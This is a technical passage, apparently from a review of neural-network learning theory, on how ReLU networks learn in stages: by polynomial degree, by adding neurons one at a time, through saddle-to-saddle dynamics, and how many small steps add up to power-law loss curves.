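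The number of directions must also lie in a narrow range,

log²d < r/log²r < r·log²r < log³d.

For d = 100 and r = 20, the natural logarithms of the outer terms are about 21 and 98, while those of the inner terms are about 2 and 180. The experiment is therefore outside the theorem's range. Taken literally, no r of two or more satisfies the condition for any d from 8 up to about e^1,600,000. The condition makes sense only in the limit of very large dimension, so for networks of practical size the evidence for this order of learning is the simulation.

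## Does the degree order hold with ReLU?

Most theorems about learning by degree exclude ReLU. Berthier and colleagues provide both the best evidence that ReLU networks follow the degree order and the clearest argument that they do not. They simulated a ReLU network that fitted the constant, linear and quadratic parts of a target one after another, but they also proved a result implying that the same kind of network can never fit a cubic part.

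### Three degrees in order

Berthier and colleagues simulated ten ReLU neurons without biases, using the link function from the opening section's worked example, He₀ − He₁ − (2/3)He₂. They numerically solved their reduced equations for the ten output weights and ten overlaps, for ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.000001, and plotted the three terms of the loss separately.

The terms fell in order of degree, but only the smaller ε gave well-separated phases. ReLU's coefficients explain this. The error in the constant part shrinks by a factor of e every ε/σ₀² = 2πε units of time. For ε = 0.001, the predicted time for the linear part is 17 times as long as that, but for ε = 0.000001 it is 1,100 times as long. The output weights and overlaps grew from one phase to the next, and some changed sign.

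Actual ReLU networks followed the reduced equations closely, both with equal learning speeds in the two layers (ε = 1) and with ε = 0.001, so the order is not an artefact of those equations. But this evidence covers only a network without biases and a target that stops at degree two, and the phases separated clearly only when the output weights learned a million times as fast as the hidden weights.

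Gerbelot and Mourrat add little about ReLU itself. Their simulations use the activation 0.4He₀ + 0.5He₁ + 0.2He₂. Its first two coefficients are nearly the same as ReLU's, but it is a quadratic polynomial with no kink.

Berthier and colleagues conjecture that higher degrees follow the same pattern, and say they did not see it because the learning times are close together. With ReLU and no biases, degree three has another obstacle, which a smaller ε can't remove.

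### A cubic target

Berthier and colleagues' argument takes two lines. For Gaussian inputs, the average of σ(wᵢ·x)·Heₖ(u·x) is σₖsᵢᵏ. If σₖ = 0, then

average of f(x)·Heₖ(u·x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢσₖsᵢᵏ = 0

loss = ½φₖ² + ½ · average of (f\* − φₖHeₖ − f)² ≥ ½φₖ²

The bound holds for all weights, so no training procedure or number of neurons can get below it. ReLU's coefficients are zero at every odd degree above 1.

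The target z³ equals 3He₁ + √6He₃. Its average square is 9 + 6 = 15, so a network that outputs zero has a loss of 7.5. The best fit a bias-free ReLU network can reach is the line 3z, with a loss of 3. Its training loss would fall from 7.5 to 3 and stay there, though the flat stretch would look like a plateau before another drop.

The same limit follows from symmetry. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, a sum of bias-free ReLU neurons is a linear function plus an even function, which takes the same value at x and −x. An odd function with no linear part has zero correlation with both if x and −x are equally likely. So the network can't learn the product x₁x₂x₃ of three ±1 inputs either. The limit applies only to networks with one hidden layer, because adding a second lets the network compute functions with a nonlinear odd part, such as max(0, x₁ + |x₂|).

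Berthier and colleagues proved that wide networks without biases can approximate any Lipschitz function (one with bounded slope) of the hidden direction, but only if every Hermite coefficient of the activation is nonzero. With a single input, a bias-free ReLU network can represent only two straight pieces that meet at zero, but in high dimension it can fit a quadratic function of z = u·x. A neuron with overlap s receives s·z plus a nearly Gaussian contribution from the other inputs. This contribution varies between neurons and acts like a random bias, so the average over many neurons is a smooth curve in z. The random bias is as often positive as negative, so the odd degrees from three on still cancel.

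### Biases restore the missing degrees

ReLU's Hermite coefficients are zero at odd degrees from 3 up because its kink is at zero. *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023) derives the coefficients by integrating by parts twice. The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except for a spike at the kink, so the coefficient at degree k ≥ 2 depends only on the value of Heₖ₋₂ at zero, which is zero when k is odd.

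A bias b moves the kink to −b. The same calculation then gives the coefficient of max(0, z + b) as

Heₖ₋₂(−b) · e^(−b²/2) / √(2πk(k−1)).

| Degree | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.249 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.072 | −0.099 |
| 4 | −0.081 | −0.054 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

A single bias can still remove a degree, as b = 1 does for degree four, but neurons with different biases don't all lack the same degree. Two neurons are enough for a cubic component. The difference max(0, z + ½) − max(0, z − ½) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1, and its degree-three coefficient is −0.144. Its degree-two coefficient is zero because the two neurons' contributions cancel.

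The biases don't have to start away from zero if training can change them. Under gradient flow, with eₖ again the error that remains at degree k, a neuron's bias changes at the rate

dbᵢ/dt = aᵢ Σₖ √(k+1) · σₖ₊₁(bᵢ) · sᵢᵏ · eₖ,

where σₖ₊₁(bᵢ) is the coefficient from the formula above. When bᵢ = 0, the factor in front of e₀ is aᵢ/2, so an error in the constant part immediately moves the bias of every neuron whose output weight is nonzero. Its degree-three coefficient is then no longer zero. Experiments agree that biases solve the problem. ReLU networks with 100 neurons and trainable biases do learn the product of three out of 50 inputs of ±1, the kind of target that a bias-free network can't learn.

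The zero-coefficient argument therefore applies to the simplified network of the theory and not to the networks people usually train, since common software includes biases by default. Networks with biases may still not learn in order of degree. Berthier and colleagues' schedule assumes that all neurons have the same coefficients, so it doesn't apply when each neuron has its own. At degree three, neurons with positive and negative biases respond in opposite ways to the same error. A cubic part can grow only if the output weights and overlaps start to depend on the biases.

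### Which theorems cover ReLU

The theorems exclude ReLU for several reasons, some more important than others. A smoothness condition may be needed only for the proof method, but a zero coefficient makes part of the target unreachable.

| Result | Condition on the activation | ReLU without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Berthier and colleagues, reduced equations | Bounded, with a condition on curvature | Fails both |
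| Gerbelot and Mourrat, times for degrees 0 and 1 | All Hermite coefficients positive | Zero at odd degrees from 3, negative at degree 4 |
| Abbe and colleagues (2022), plain staircases | Smooth, with nonzero derivatives at zero | Has a kink at zero |
| Abbe and colleagues (2023), order of coordinates | Bounded and smooth, with nonzero coefficients up to the target's degree | Fails all three |
| Zhou and colleagues, many directions | Even | Covered if neurons start in opposite pairs |

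Berthier and colleagues' curvature condition requires the average of σ(G)σ(G′), where G and G′ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation s, to have a bounded second derivative in s. For ReLU, this derivative is 1/(2π√(1 − s²)), which grows without limit as two neurons become parallel. The violation may matter little in the simulations, because small overlaps leave different neurons far from parallel. The quadratic target also falls outside the theorem, which requires a bounded target.

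The opposite pairs in Zhou and colleagues' theorem make ReLU even, which removes its linear part, and the theorem's targets have no linear part either. The theorem therefore does not cover how a ReLU network goes from degree one to degree two, the step in Berthier and colleagues' simulation.

*Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) covers ReLU neurons with random biases. Its target is a sum of many single-index polynomials in nearly perpendicular directions, each with an information exponent above two. For ReLU, the result requires all nonzero Hermite coefficients of each link function to have the same sign. This helps because, by the formula for biases, all coefficients of max(0, z + b) up to degree five are positive when b is below −√3 ≈ −1.73. The coefficients of such a neuron have the same signs as those of a target like He₃ + He₅, so both components pull it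 towards the hidden direction. If the target's coefficients are all negative, a neuron with output weight −1 is pulled towards the hidden direction in the same way.

Oko and colleagues train the hidden weights first, rescaling them to length one after every step. They use the correlation loss so that neurons do not influence each other. With ReLU, they then flip the signs of the weights of randomly chosen neurons before fitting the output layer. The theorem shows that ReLU neurons find the directions, but it does not address the order in which the network fits the degrees.

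Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, criticise Abbe and colleagues' 2023 analysis for relying on a nonstandard activation and algorithm. They are right about the algorithm, which trains the layers in turn and modifies the weights after every step. Their criticism of the activation is less precise, because part of Abbe and colleagues' theorem covers a class of smooth activations. Abbe and colleagues also saw the loss fall in steps in a five-layer ReLU network outside the theorem's assumptions. Town and colleagues' own theorem covers ReLU, but its stages are counted in neurons, not degrees.

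### Two ReLU neurons

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, make a similar complaint about earlier theory. They list analyses that assume nearly perpendicular teacher neurons, a start close to the solution, activations with a high information exponent, or modified training algorithms. They instead study gradient flow on the squared loss for the target

f\*(x) = max(0, v₁·x) + max(0, v₂·x),

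where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at an angle α of at most 90°. The student network has two ReLU neurons as well, with small starting weights, no biases, and output weights fixed at one. The inputs are Gaussian.

Let z₁ be the coordinate along the bisector of v₁ and v₂, and z₂ the coordinate along v₁ − v₂. With a = cos(α/2) and b = sin(α/2), the target becomes

max(0, az₁ + bz₂) + max(0, az₁ − bz₂).

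The linear part of each neuron is half the expression inside it, so the z₂ terms cancel and the linear part of the target is ½(az₁ + bz₂) + ½(az₁ − bz₂) = az₁. Changing the sign of z₂ swaps the two neurons, so every component of odd degree in z₂ is zero. The lowest-degree component involving z₂ is the quadratic term (b²/√π)He₂(z₂). The activation and the target along the bisector both have information exponent one, but the target has leap two.

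The student's first stage depends on the linear part. While the weights are small, the student neurons barely affect each other, and each turns towards the bisector at a speed inversely proportional to its length. Both neurons line up with the bisector almost at once and then grow. The sum r of their lengths follows dr/dt = r₊ − r, where r₊ is a constant that depends on α and is about 1.51 for perpendicular teacher neurons. Growth is fastest at the beginning, so the loss falls immediately, without a first plateau. This happens because the output weights are fixed, so the push on a small neuron doesn't shrink with its size.

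If the neurons start with nearly equal lengths, they approach a saddle where they are identical. For perpendicular teacher neurons, the network at this saddle computes 1.51 · max(0, z₁). The table compares this function's Hermite components with the target's.

| Component | Target | Student at the saddle |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.798 | 0.603 |
| z₁ | 0.707 | 0.755 |
| He₂(z₁) | 0.282 | 0.426 |
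| He₂(z₂) | 0.282 | 0 |

The loss starts at about 0.659 and is about 0.0885 at this saddle. A network that had learned degrees zero and one exactly, and nothing else, would have a loss of 0.0908, so the two plateaus would look almost identical on a plot. But the student has a constant term that is a quarter too small, too much of one quadratic term, and none of the other. This plateau therefore falls between learning the bisector and learning the splitting direction, not between learning degree one and learning degree two.

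The plateau is the same kind of symmetric state that Saad and Solla found in 1995, but the student's linear part is 7% too large here, and in their case it was exactly right.

The neurons have to move apart to leave the saddle. The loss curves downwards most steeply when they separate along z₂, and half as steeply when they separate along any of the other d − 2 irrelevant directions. When the teacher neurons are perpendicular, a small separation along z₂ grows like e^(0.6t). This separation starts very small, and a higher input dimension makes it smaller relative to the length of the weight vectors.

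Li and colleagues proved how long the escape takes for a set of starting points that random Gaussian weights hit with constant probability. If the starting weights have a small enough standard deviation δ, the neurons split after a time of

(1/μ − 1) · ln(1/δ) + ½ ln d,

up to a bounded error, where μ is the growth rate along z₂ (0.6 in this example). Raising the dimension from 100 to 10,000 thus adds about 2.3 units of time. In simulations with δ = 0.0001 and random starts, the splitting time rose in proportion to ln d with slopes close to ½. The time from the split to the solution hardly changed with d. The dependence on d therefore comes from the quadratic stage, where the leap is two.

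Li and colleagues proved that training escapes the plateau and reaches the correct solution from all but a negligible set of starting points. They also proved that every critical point with both student weights nonzero is either a saddle or a global minimum. This is a complete account of a staged ReLU problem without a modified algorithm, although it uses gradient flow and the exact average loss.

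Their analysis also shows that if the correlation loss replaces the squared loss and the weights have length one, as in earlier simplifications, the unique minimum has all student neurons on the bisector. The neurons would collapse but never split, because the correlation loss omits the interaction that pushes them apart. Oko and colleagues use the correlation loss, but their targets have no linear part that could pull all neurons to a common direction.

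The two stages also depend on the teacher neurons having equal output weights. If the weights are c₁ and c₂, the target contains the linear term ½b(c₁ − c₂)z₂. For perpendicular neurons with weights 1.2 and 0.8, its coefficient is 0.14. When the weights differ, the leap is one, so the linear part alone is enough to identify the splitting direction.

### Polynomial activations without plateaus

When the target is a product of three out of 50 inputs of ±1, ReLU networks learn in clearer steps than networks with the smooth activation z³, although ReLU's kink and zero coefficients might suggest the reverse. The ReLU networks show long plateaus and sharp drops at every batch size. In two-layer z³ networks with 1,000 neurons, validation error declines steadily, and it falls faster when the network is wider or the batches are larger. Both kinds of network are trained by SGD with a loss that is zero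 once the output has the right sign and a size of at least one.

The reason is not known, but the number of weights may explain it. Fifty inputs form 19,600 products of three different inputs, and a z³ neuron contains all of them, each with a coefficient of 6wᵢwⱼwₖ. A network with 1,000 neurons has 50,000 hidden weights, more than enough to build any one product through small changes to many weights. Training could then stay close to the fixed-feature regime, where the loss has no saddles. A narrower network would have to move its weights further, which is consistent with the slower progress at smaller widths.

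This target has only one component, so the comparison does not test the order in which degrees are learned. It does show that the same target can produce a plateau with one activation and none with another.

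## ReLU networks that add one neuron at a time, 2022 to 2026

Several groups have described staged learning in ReLU networks as adding one working neuron at each stage, without using polynomial degree. When the input is a single number, a ReLU neuron adds one kink, a point where the function's slope changes. On the plateau in Li and colleagues' two-neuron problem, the network computes the function of a single neuron, which fits this account.

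A neuron with tiny weights behaves differently with ReLU than with a smooth activation such as tanh. A tiny tanh neuron is nearly linear, because tanh(0.01z) is almost exactly 0.01z. A ReLU neuron has the same shape at every scale, because max(0, 0.01z) equals 0.01·max(0, z). As it grows from tiny weights, it therefore adds its constant, linear, quadratic and higher parts together, in fixed proportions.

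### Direction first, length later

Suppose that a two-layer ReLU network f trains on n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the squared loss. Take one neuron with hidden weights w and output weight a, and define

D = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) xᵢ,

where the sum covers the examples that activate the neuron. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D, so a² − ‖w‖² never changes. If |a| and ‖w‖ start equal, they stay equal. With s for the sign of a and v for the direction w/‖w‖, the two equations become

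d ln‖w‖/dt = s(v·D)  and  dv/dt = s(D − (v·D)v).

Neither right-hand side depends on the length of w. The direction therefore turns towards sD in a time that doesn't depend on the size α of the starting weights, while the length takes about ln(1/α)/‖D‖ to reach ordinary size. For small α, the neuron's direction settles while its weights are still tiny.

During this phase the network's output is close to zero, so D depends only on the labels and on which examples activate the neuron. Neurons activated by the same examples turn toward the same direction, so many random directions collapse to a few. Researchers call this early alignment.

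In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) followed training from this phase to the end. They assumed that the training inputs are perpendicular, which stops a neuron from turning while it grows. If the inputs also have length one, example i changes only the component of w along xᵢ, at the rate a(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/n if the example activates the neuron and zero otherwise. A neuron with a positive output weight thus grows along the positively labelled examples that activate it. Its components along the negatively labelled ones shrink until those examples no longer activate it.

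Their theorem also assumes that at least one neuron with a positive output weight responds to every positively labelled example, and at least one with a negative output weight to every negatively labelled example. Let D₊ and D₋ be the averages of yᵢxᵢ over the two groups of examples, with both sums divided by n, and suppose that D₊ is longer. The neurons aligned with D₊ grow first, and the sum u of their squared lengths follows

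du/dt = 2‖D₊‖u(1 − u/(n‖D₊‖)).

This is the logistic equation that a mode in a linear network follows. The network fits all positive labels at about time ln(1/α)/‖D₊‖ and all negative labels at about ln(1/α)/‖D₋‖, and it stays near a saddle between those times. It ends with zero training loss and, as α goes to 0, the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

Boursier and colleagues simulated 60 neurons on two data points, with label −1 at x = −0.5 and label 1 at x = 2. A second input, always equal to one, serves as a bias and makes the two input vectors perpendicular. D₊ is twice as long as D₋ here, so the second escape should come at about twice the time of the first. Training left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000. The trained network computes

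0.2·max(0, 2x + 1) − 0.4·max(0, 2 − x),

which is a straight line between the two points and bends at each of them. A straight line everywhere would also fit the data, but it would need more weight. Half the sum of squared weights is 1.34 for the function with two kinks and 2 for the line. A degree-one function was available, and the network still learned one neuron and then another.

The assumption about the starting neurons requires a very wide network. A random neuron has the right sign and responds to 32 given examples with probability 2⁻³³, so a network would need about 8.6 billion neurons to contain one such neuron on average. Boursier and colleagues predicted that narrower networks would pass through one saddle per kink.

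### A rule that predicts every jump

Town and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2026 for much narrower networks. They kept the perpendicular inputs of length one and started each neuron in a random direction, with |a| = ‖w‖ = α and a random sign for a. As α goes to zero, with time measured in units of ln(1/α), the weights converge to a path that is constant except at a few jumps. At each jump, one neuron goes from zero to its final value and fits every remaining example that activates it and whose label has the same sign as a.

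One can calculate the jumps without training the network:

1. For each neuron, list the examples that activate it at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight.
2. Write the neuron's length as α^(−ℓ). The exponent ℓ starts at −1, and the neuron reaches ordinary size when ℓ is 0. Between jumps, ℓ rises at the constant rate √(Σyᵢ²)/n, where the sum covers the examples on the list that the network has not yet fitted.
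3. The neuron whose ℓ reaches 0 first jumps and fits the remaining examples on its list.
4. Remove those examples from all other lists, which slows some of the other neurons down. Continue from the current values of ℓ.

Suppose a network has three neurons with positive output weights and trains on four examples with labels 3, 2, 2 and 1. Neuron A responds to examples 1 and 2, B to 2 and 3, and C to 3 and 4. The starting loss is 2.25.

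| Rescaled time | Neuron that jumps | Examples it fits | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | A | 1 and 2 | 0.625 |
| 1.54 | B | 3 | 0.125 |
| 2.10 | C | 4 | 0 |

After the first jump, C grows faster than B, at a rate of 0.56 versus 0.50. B still jumps before C because it grew faster before the first jump and has less left to grow. The next saddle therefore depends on growth during earlier plateaus as well as on the current saddle.

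The linear function with weight vector Σyᵢxᵢ fits all four labels exactly because the inputs are perpendicular. A learner that started with the best linear function would therefore reach zero loss in one stage, but the ReLU network takes three. So ReLU networks don't always learn in order of degree. This doesn't contradict the results for Gaussian inputs, where the loss is an average over the whole distribution and a linear function usually can't fit the target.

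Each example needs a neuron that responds to it and has the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so m neurons all miss a given example with probability (¾)^m. The network then fits all n examples with high probability once m is somewhat above ln n/ln(4/3). With 64 examples, 15 neurons miss about one example on average, while 30 neurons have about a 1% chance of missing any. The theorem also requires the width to stay below a limit that grows exponentially with the number of examples, which ensures that no two neurons start with the same list. Town and colleagues believe they could remove this limit by treating neurons with the same list as one.

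To test the rule, they trained six neurons on 64 perpendicular inputs in 64 dimensions, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. They used only positive labels, because positive and negative labels give two independent processes whose drops in loss would overlap in the plot. The neurons started with a length of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, so the researchers stored rescaled weights and tracked the logarithm of the scale separately. The loss alternated between long plateaus and sudden drops, which came at the calculated times. The first drop came after about 507,000 training steps. Under the rule, a neuron that responds to half the examples, with labels of average square one, needs about 566,000 steps, and the fastest of six should take somewhat less.

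The logarithm of each neuron's length rose in straight segments, and the slope fell whenever another neuron fitted some of the same examples. With six neurons and only positive signs, a little over a third of random starts cover all 64 examples, as this run's did.

Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels share its sign, so the number of stages grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of examples, n. Town and colleagues proved that, for labels of bounded size, the final network's sum of squared weights grows like √n, as does the smallest possible sum. In the example with four labels, half this sum is √13 + 2 + 1 ≈ 6.6, compared with a minimum of √18 ≈ 4.2.

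Boursier and colleagues proved a version of incremental learning for ReLU networks with one intermediate saddle. Town and colleagues later proved it for any number of saddles and a realistic width, though their description of this theorem as the first rigorous proof of incremental learning for ReLU networks is a little too strong. The theorem's main limitation is that it requires perpendicular inputs. At most d inputs can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, and real datasets usually have many similar examples.

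### Two similar inputs with different labels

Neurons can also switch on and off for particular examples during training, which the theorems for perpendicular inputs rule out after the early phase. In *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, Wang and Ma (2023) analysed a dataset with two distinct inputs, x₊ labelled +1 and x₋ labelled −1, separated by a small angle Δ. The dataset contains p times as many copies of x₊ as of x₋. They proved that when only the hidden weights are trained, with the exponential loss, training goes through four phases.

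- **Alignment.** Neurons with positive output weights that remain active turn towards the average of yᵢxᵢ, and those with negative output weights turn to a direction perpendicular to x₊. More than half of all neurons stop responding to either input for good. The network labels everything positive, so its accuracy is p/(1 + p).
- **Accuracy plateau.** Accuracy stays at this value for a time proportional to p/(κ²Δ²), where κ sets the size of the output weights, and then rises to 100%.
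- **Simplification.** All active positive neurons stop responding to x₋. The network now behaves almost like two neurons, one for each input.
- **Complication.** The active negative neurons begin to respond to x₊ again. After that, no neuron changes which inputs it responds to, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

In the numerical example, p is 4 and Δ is 12°, so the plateau is at 80% accuracy. Halving the angle would make the plateau four times as long. Smaller hidden weights would lengthen a plateau near the saddle at the origin, but not this one, because it comes from the similarity of the two inputs. The theorem describes the plateau in accuracy, not in loss.

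In this example, the network as a whole becomes simpler before it becomes more complex. The theorem applies only when the ratio of the initial hidden weights to the output weights is at most of order Δ⁸, which is about 0.000004 when Δ is 12°. In Wang and Ma's simulations, training still went through similar phases when they added random noise to the data.

### Why a wide network can act like a narrow one

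Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation that does not depend on special inputs. It covers any layer that sums the contributions of separate units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. They measure simplicity by effective width.

The argument starts from Fukumizu and Amari's result that the critical points of a narrow network reappear in wider ones. The added unit can duplicate an existing unit or, if a unit with zero weights outputs zero, have all its weights set to zero. Zhang and colleagues add constructions for particular activations. For ReLU, the duplicate's hidden weights can be any positive multiple of the original's, with the output weights adjusted to match. The saddles that ReLU networks approached in their simulations are of this kind.

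The next step concerns invariant manifolds, sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is on them. For ReLU, the vector D above depends only on which examples activate the neuron, and therefore on the direction of w but not on its length. Suppose that two neurons satisfy w₂ = γw₁ and a₂ = γa₁ for some positive γ. Both then have the same D, so

dw₂/dt = a₂D = γa₁D = γ·dw₁/dt,

and the same holds for the output weights. The neurons stay proportional forever and together compute what one neuron could compute. A network with 100 neurons in two proportional groups has an effective width of two for the rest of training.

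This property links one saddle to the next. At a saddle of effective width one, a suitable small push moves the weights onto a manifold of effective width two. Gradient flow stays on that manifold and approaches a critical point there, which is usually another saddle if two units can't fit the data. This process repeats in saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Training from random weights follows such a path only if the weights start close to a manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs and leave each saddle close to a manifold with only a few more. ReLU networks with small starting weights plausibly meet both conditions. The weights start close to zero, which is itself such a manifold, and early alignment makes the neurons nearly proportional, so the weights leave the saddle close to a manifold with few effective units.

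For tanh, D also contains the slope of the activation, 1 − tanh²(w·x), which depends on the length of w, so proportional tanh neurons don't stay proportional. At small weights tanh is nearly linear, so all neurons still turn to a common direction, but the network doesn't stay close to a single effective unit as the weights grow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

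S-shaped activations can still produce plateaus. Saad and Solla's plateau occurs with such an activation, but their output weights are fixed at one and their hidden units become identical, and identical units stay identical under any activation.

Some activations separate the units in another way. If a unit's output is quadratic in its hidden weights, its growth near zero resembles dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at 0.001 then reaches 1 at time 999, when a unit that started at 0.0008 is still at 0.004. Units that start at similar sizes therefore grow one at a time. The same happens with the activation z·tanh(z), which is quadratic near zero.

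For ReLU, the steps of the argument have different levels of support.

| Step | Support for ReLU |
|---|---|
| Critical points of narrow networks reappear in wider ones | Proved for any data |
| Proportional neurons stay proportional | Proved for any data |
| Paths connect saddles of neighbouring effective width | Follows from the proofs if the flow converges |
| Training from small random weights follows these paths | Proved for perpendicular inputs, conjectured otherwise |

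Zhang and colleagues also don't know whether their list of critical points is complete. If it isn't, a network on a plateau might compute a function that no narrower network of the same kind can compute.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons and starting weights of about 10⁻⁶ on pairs of MNIST digits. The loss fell in two abrupt drops. The largest singular value of the hidden weight matrix grew at the first drop and the second largest at the second, while the third stayed near zero. The plateau between the drops was longer for 3 and 5 than for the easier pair 0 and 1. These results agree with growth in effective width, but a linear network behaves the same way on this task, so the experiment gives little information about kinks. Zhang and colleagues also found that changes to the width, the data and the starting weights shortened or removed the plateaus in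 some architectures.

### Leaving zero in a deep network

In a deep network, a stage need not add exactly one neuron, even at the first saddle. Bantzis and colleagues studied how a deep ReLU network leaves the origin. Near zero, the leading weight-dependent term of the loss is proportional to the L-th power of the weights' overall size, where L is the number of layers. The weights first turn towards an escape direction, along which the gradient increases their size without turning them, and then grow along it. The optimal escape direction is the one with the highest escape speed.

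Bantzis and colleagues proved that the deeper weight matrices in the optimal direction are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest account for a fraction of the sum of squared singular values that is at most of order 1/√ℓ. The constant in this bound is large and depends on how far the optimal speed falls below an upper limit set by the size of the data and the loss gradient. If the limit is twice the optimal speed, the bound drops below 100% only after about layer 450, so it does not constrain networks of ordinary depth.

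Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network without biases on MNIST and saw two saddles. After the network left the first saddle, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second large singular value appeared towards the end of training.

They also found a case where the optimal first step needs several neurons. Eight points lie evenly spaced on a circle, and the labels alternate between +1 and −1. If all weight matrices have rank one, a three-layer network can compute only a single-neuron function, and its escape speed is at most √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. A direction with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. It uses four neurons in the first layer and one in the second to compute

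¼·max(0, |x₁| − |x₂|).

Gradient descent with the total weight held fixed found this faster direction more often in wider networks. Bantzis and colleagues therefore suggest measuring complexity by bottleneck rank, the smallest number of intermediate values through which one can compute the function. Here the rank is one, because the function depends only on |x₁| − |x₂|. They conjecture that each later saddle raises the bottleneck rank, but their theorems cover only the first escape.

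Rawal and DeWeese worked out how long the first escape takes in deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GELU. They start the first r layers at a small scale ε and leave the others at ordinary size. If the small layers grow together, the size w of each follows approximately

dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1),

where κ is the combined strength of the other layers and Γ is the length of the average of y·x. The table gives the time to reach w = 0.5 when κΓ = 1.

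| Small layers | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | 4,998 | 499,998 |

The equation is exact only for small weights in a simple linear chain, but Rawal and DeWeese proved that the dependence on ε also holds for full nonlinear networks. Total depth changes only the constant factor, so a 20-layer network with two small layers has a short first plateau. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, escape times were inversely proportional to Γ, as the theory predicts, with the constant set from one measurement.

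The theorem doesn't cover ReLU because ReLU has a kink at zero, but Bantzis and colleagues' equations give the same kind of delay when all layers start small. If the initial weights have scale ε, the time to escape the saddle along an escape direction is logarithmic in 1/ε for two layers and grows like ε^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers.

The activation determines what the network learns during the escape. With a smooth activation and a single output, the network is nearly linear near the origin and grows along one direction, which the linear part of the target sets. If the target is a sum of several neurons, the network begins to learn all of them together, in fixed proportions, during this degree-one stage. The analysis ends before the next stage and requires Γ to be positive, so it does not cover targets without a linear part.

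### Training that stops too early

Early alignment can also leave a network with too few directions. In Town and colleagues' setting, where the inputs are perpendicular, the network never fits an example if no neuron responds to it with the right sign, and training ends at a positive loss. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Boursier and Flammarion, among others, on a more general form of this problem, in which the hidden weights line up with a few misleading directions although the best solution needs neurons that point in every direction. A network can then stop at a simple function, before reaching the last stage, even when it has enough neurons to fit the data.

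Results from statistical physics suggest that ReLU networks get stuck less easily than networks with S-shaped activations in one respect. In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) compared the two kinds of network as students with K hidden units, each learning from a teacher of the same size. They kept the output weights fixed, as in Saad and Solla's model, and studied when each student unit matches a particular teacher unit.

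Oostwal and colleagues varied the number of training examples rather than following a training run. They assigned each setting of the weights a probability that decreases as its training error increases, as in a physical system at a given temperature, and then found the most probable settings. To simplify the calculation, they assumed a high temperature and a correspondingly large training set.

For S-shaped units with K above 3, specialisation appears abruptly at a critical number of examples. A poor state, in which all units do roughly the same job, remains stable against small changes even for very large training sets, and training can stay in it for a long time. For ReLU, specialisation sets in continuously for every K, and two specialised states replace the unspecialised one. Each student unit overlaps most with one teacher unit in the first state, and least with one teacher unit in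 the second. The two states have similar errors, which become equal as K goes to infinity. Training simulations agreed with the calculation.

Even if a network changes continuously as the number of examples grows, its loss can still plateau during training. Li and colleagues' two ReLU neurons train on the exact average loss, which corresponds to unlimited data, but still stay on a plateau until they split. An abrupt change at a critical number of examples also does not imply a sudden drop in loss during training on a fixed dataset. The physics result concerns whether an unspecialised state can trap the network once there is enough data, and it implies that this is less likely for ReLU, at least when student and teacher have the same size.

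## Why many training curves show no steps

The targets in the theorems so far have a few parts, each accounting for a large share of the loss. But the loss of a large network on real data usually falls smoothly after a short initial phase, often as a power law in the number of training steps. A network can learn in a strict order and still produce such a curve if it learns many parts at closely spaced times. With other starting weights or other data, learning has no stages.

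### Sudden steps that add up to a power law

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved this for a target that is a sum of many neurons,

f\*(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x),

with Gaussian inputs, perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_P and non-negative weights in decreasing order. The function σ is even and has an information exponent k above two, so each neuron on its own would cause a long plateau. The student network has m neurons of the form |w|²·σ(w·x/|w|), starts from tiny weights, and trains by online SGD on the squared loss, with no separate phases for the two layers.

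Take σ = He₄, and let S be the squared overlap of a student neuron with a target direction of weight a. While S is small, gradient flow gives dS/dt ≈ 8aS², so

S(t) = 1 / (1/S₀ − 8at).

For d = 1,000 and S₀ = 1/d, the overlap becomes large at time 125/a. It is only 0.1 after 99% of that time, so the network learns each direction abruptly. The student neuron's length grows only after its direction is right. Once it fits its target neuron, the target neuron's contribution disappears from the error and no longer attracts the other student neurons.

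Suppose the weights are aₚ = 1/p and all overlaps start at 1/d. The network then learns neuron p at time 125p. If we leave out a factor of ½, the loss starts at 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.645, and learning neuron p lowers it by 1/p².

| Neurons learned | Time | Loss left | Share of the loss removed by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 2 | 250 | 0.395 | 39% |
| 5 | 625 | 0.181 | 18% |
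| 10 | 1,250 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 100 | 12,500 | 0.00995 | 1% |

After the network has learned p neurons, the loss is close to 1/p, and therefore proportional to 1/t. The network learns the hundredth neuron as abruptly as the first, but that step lowers the loss by only 1%, so it is harder to see than the first two or three.

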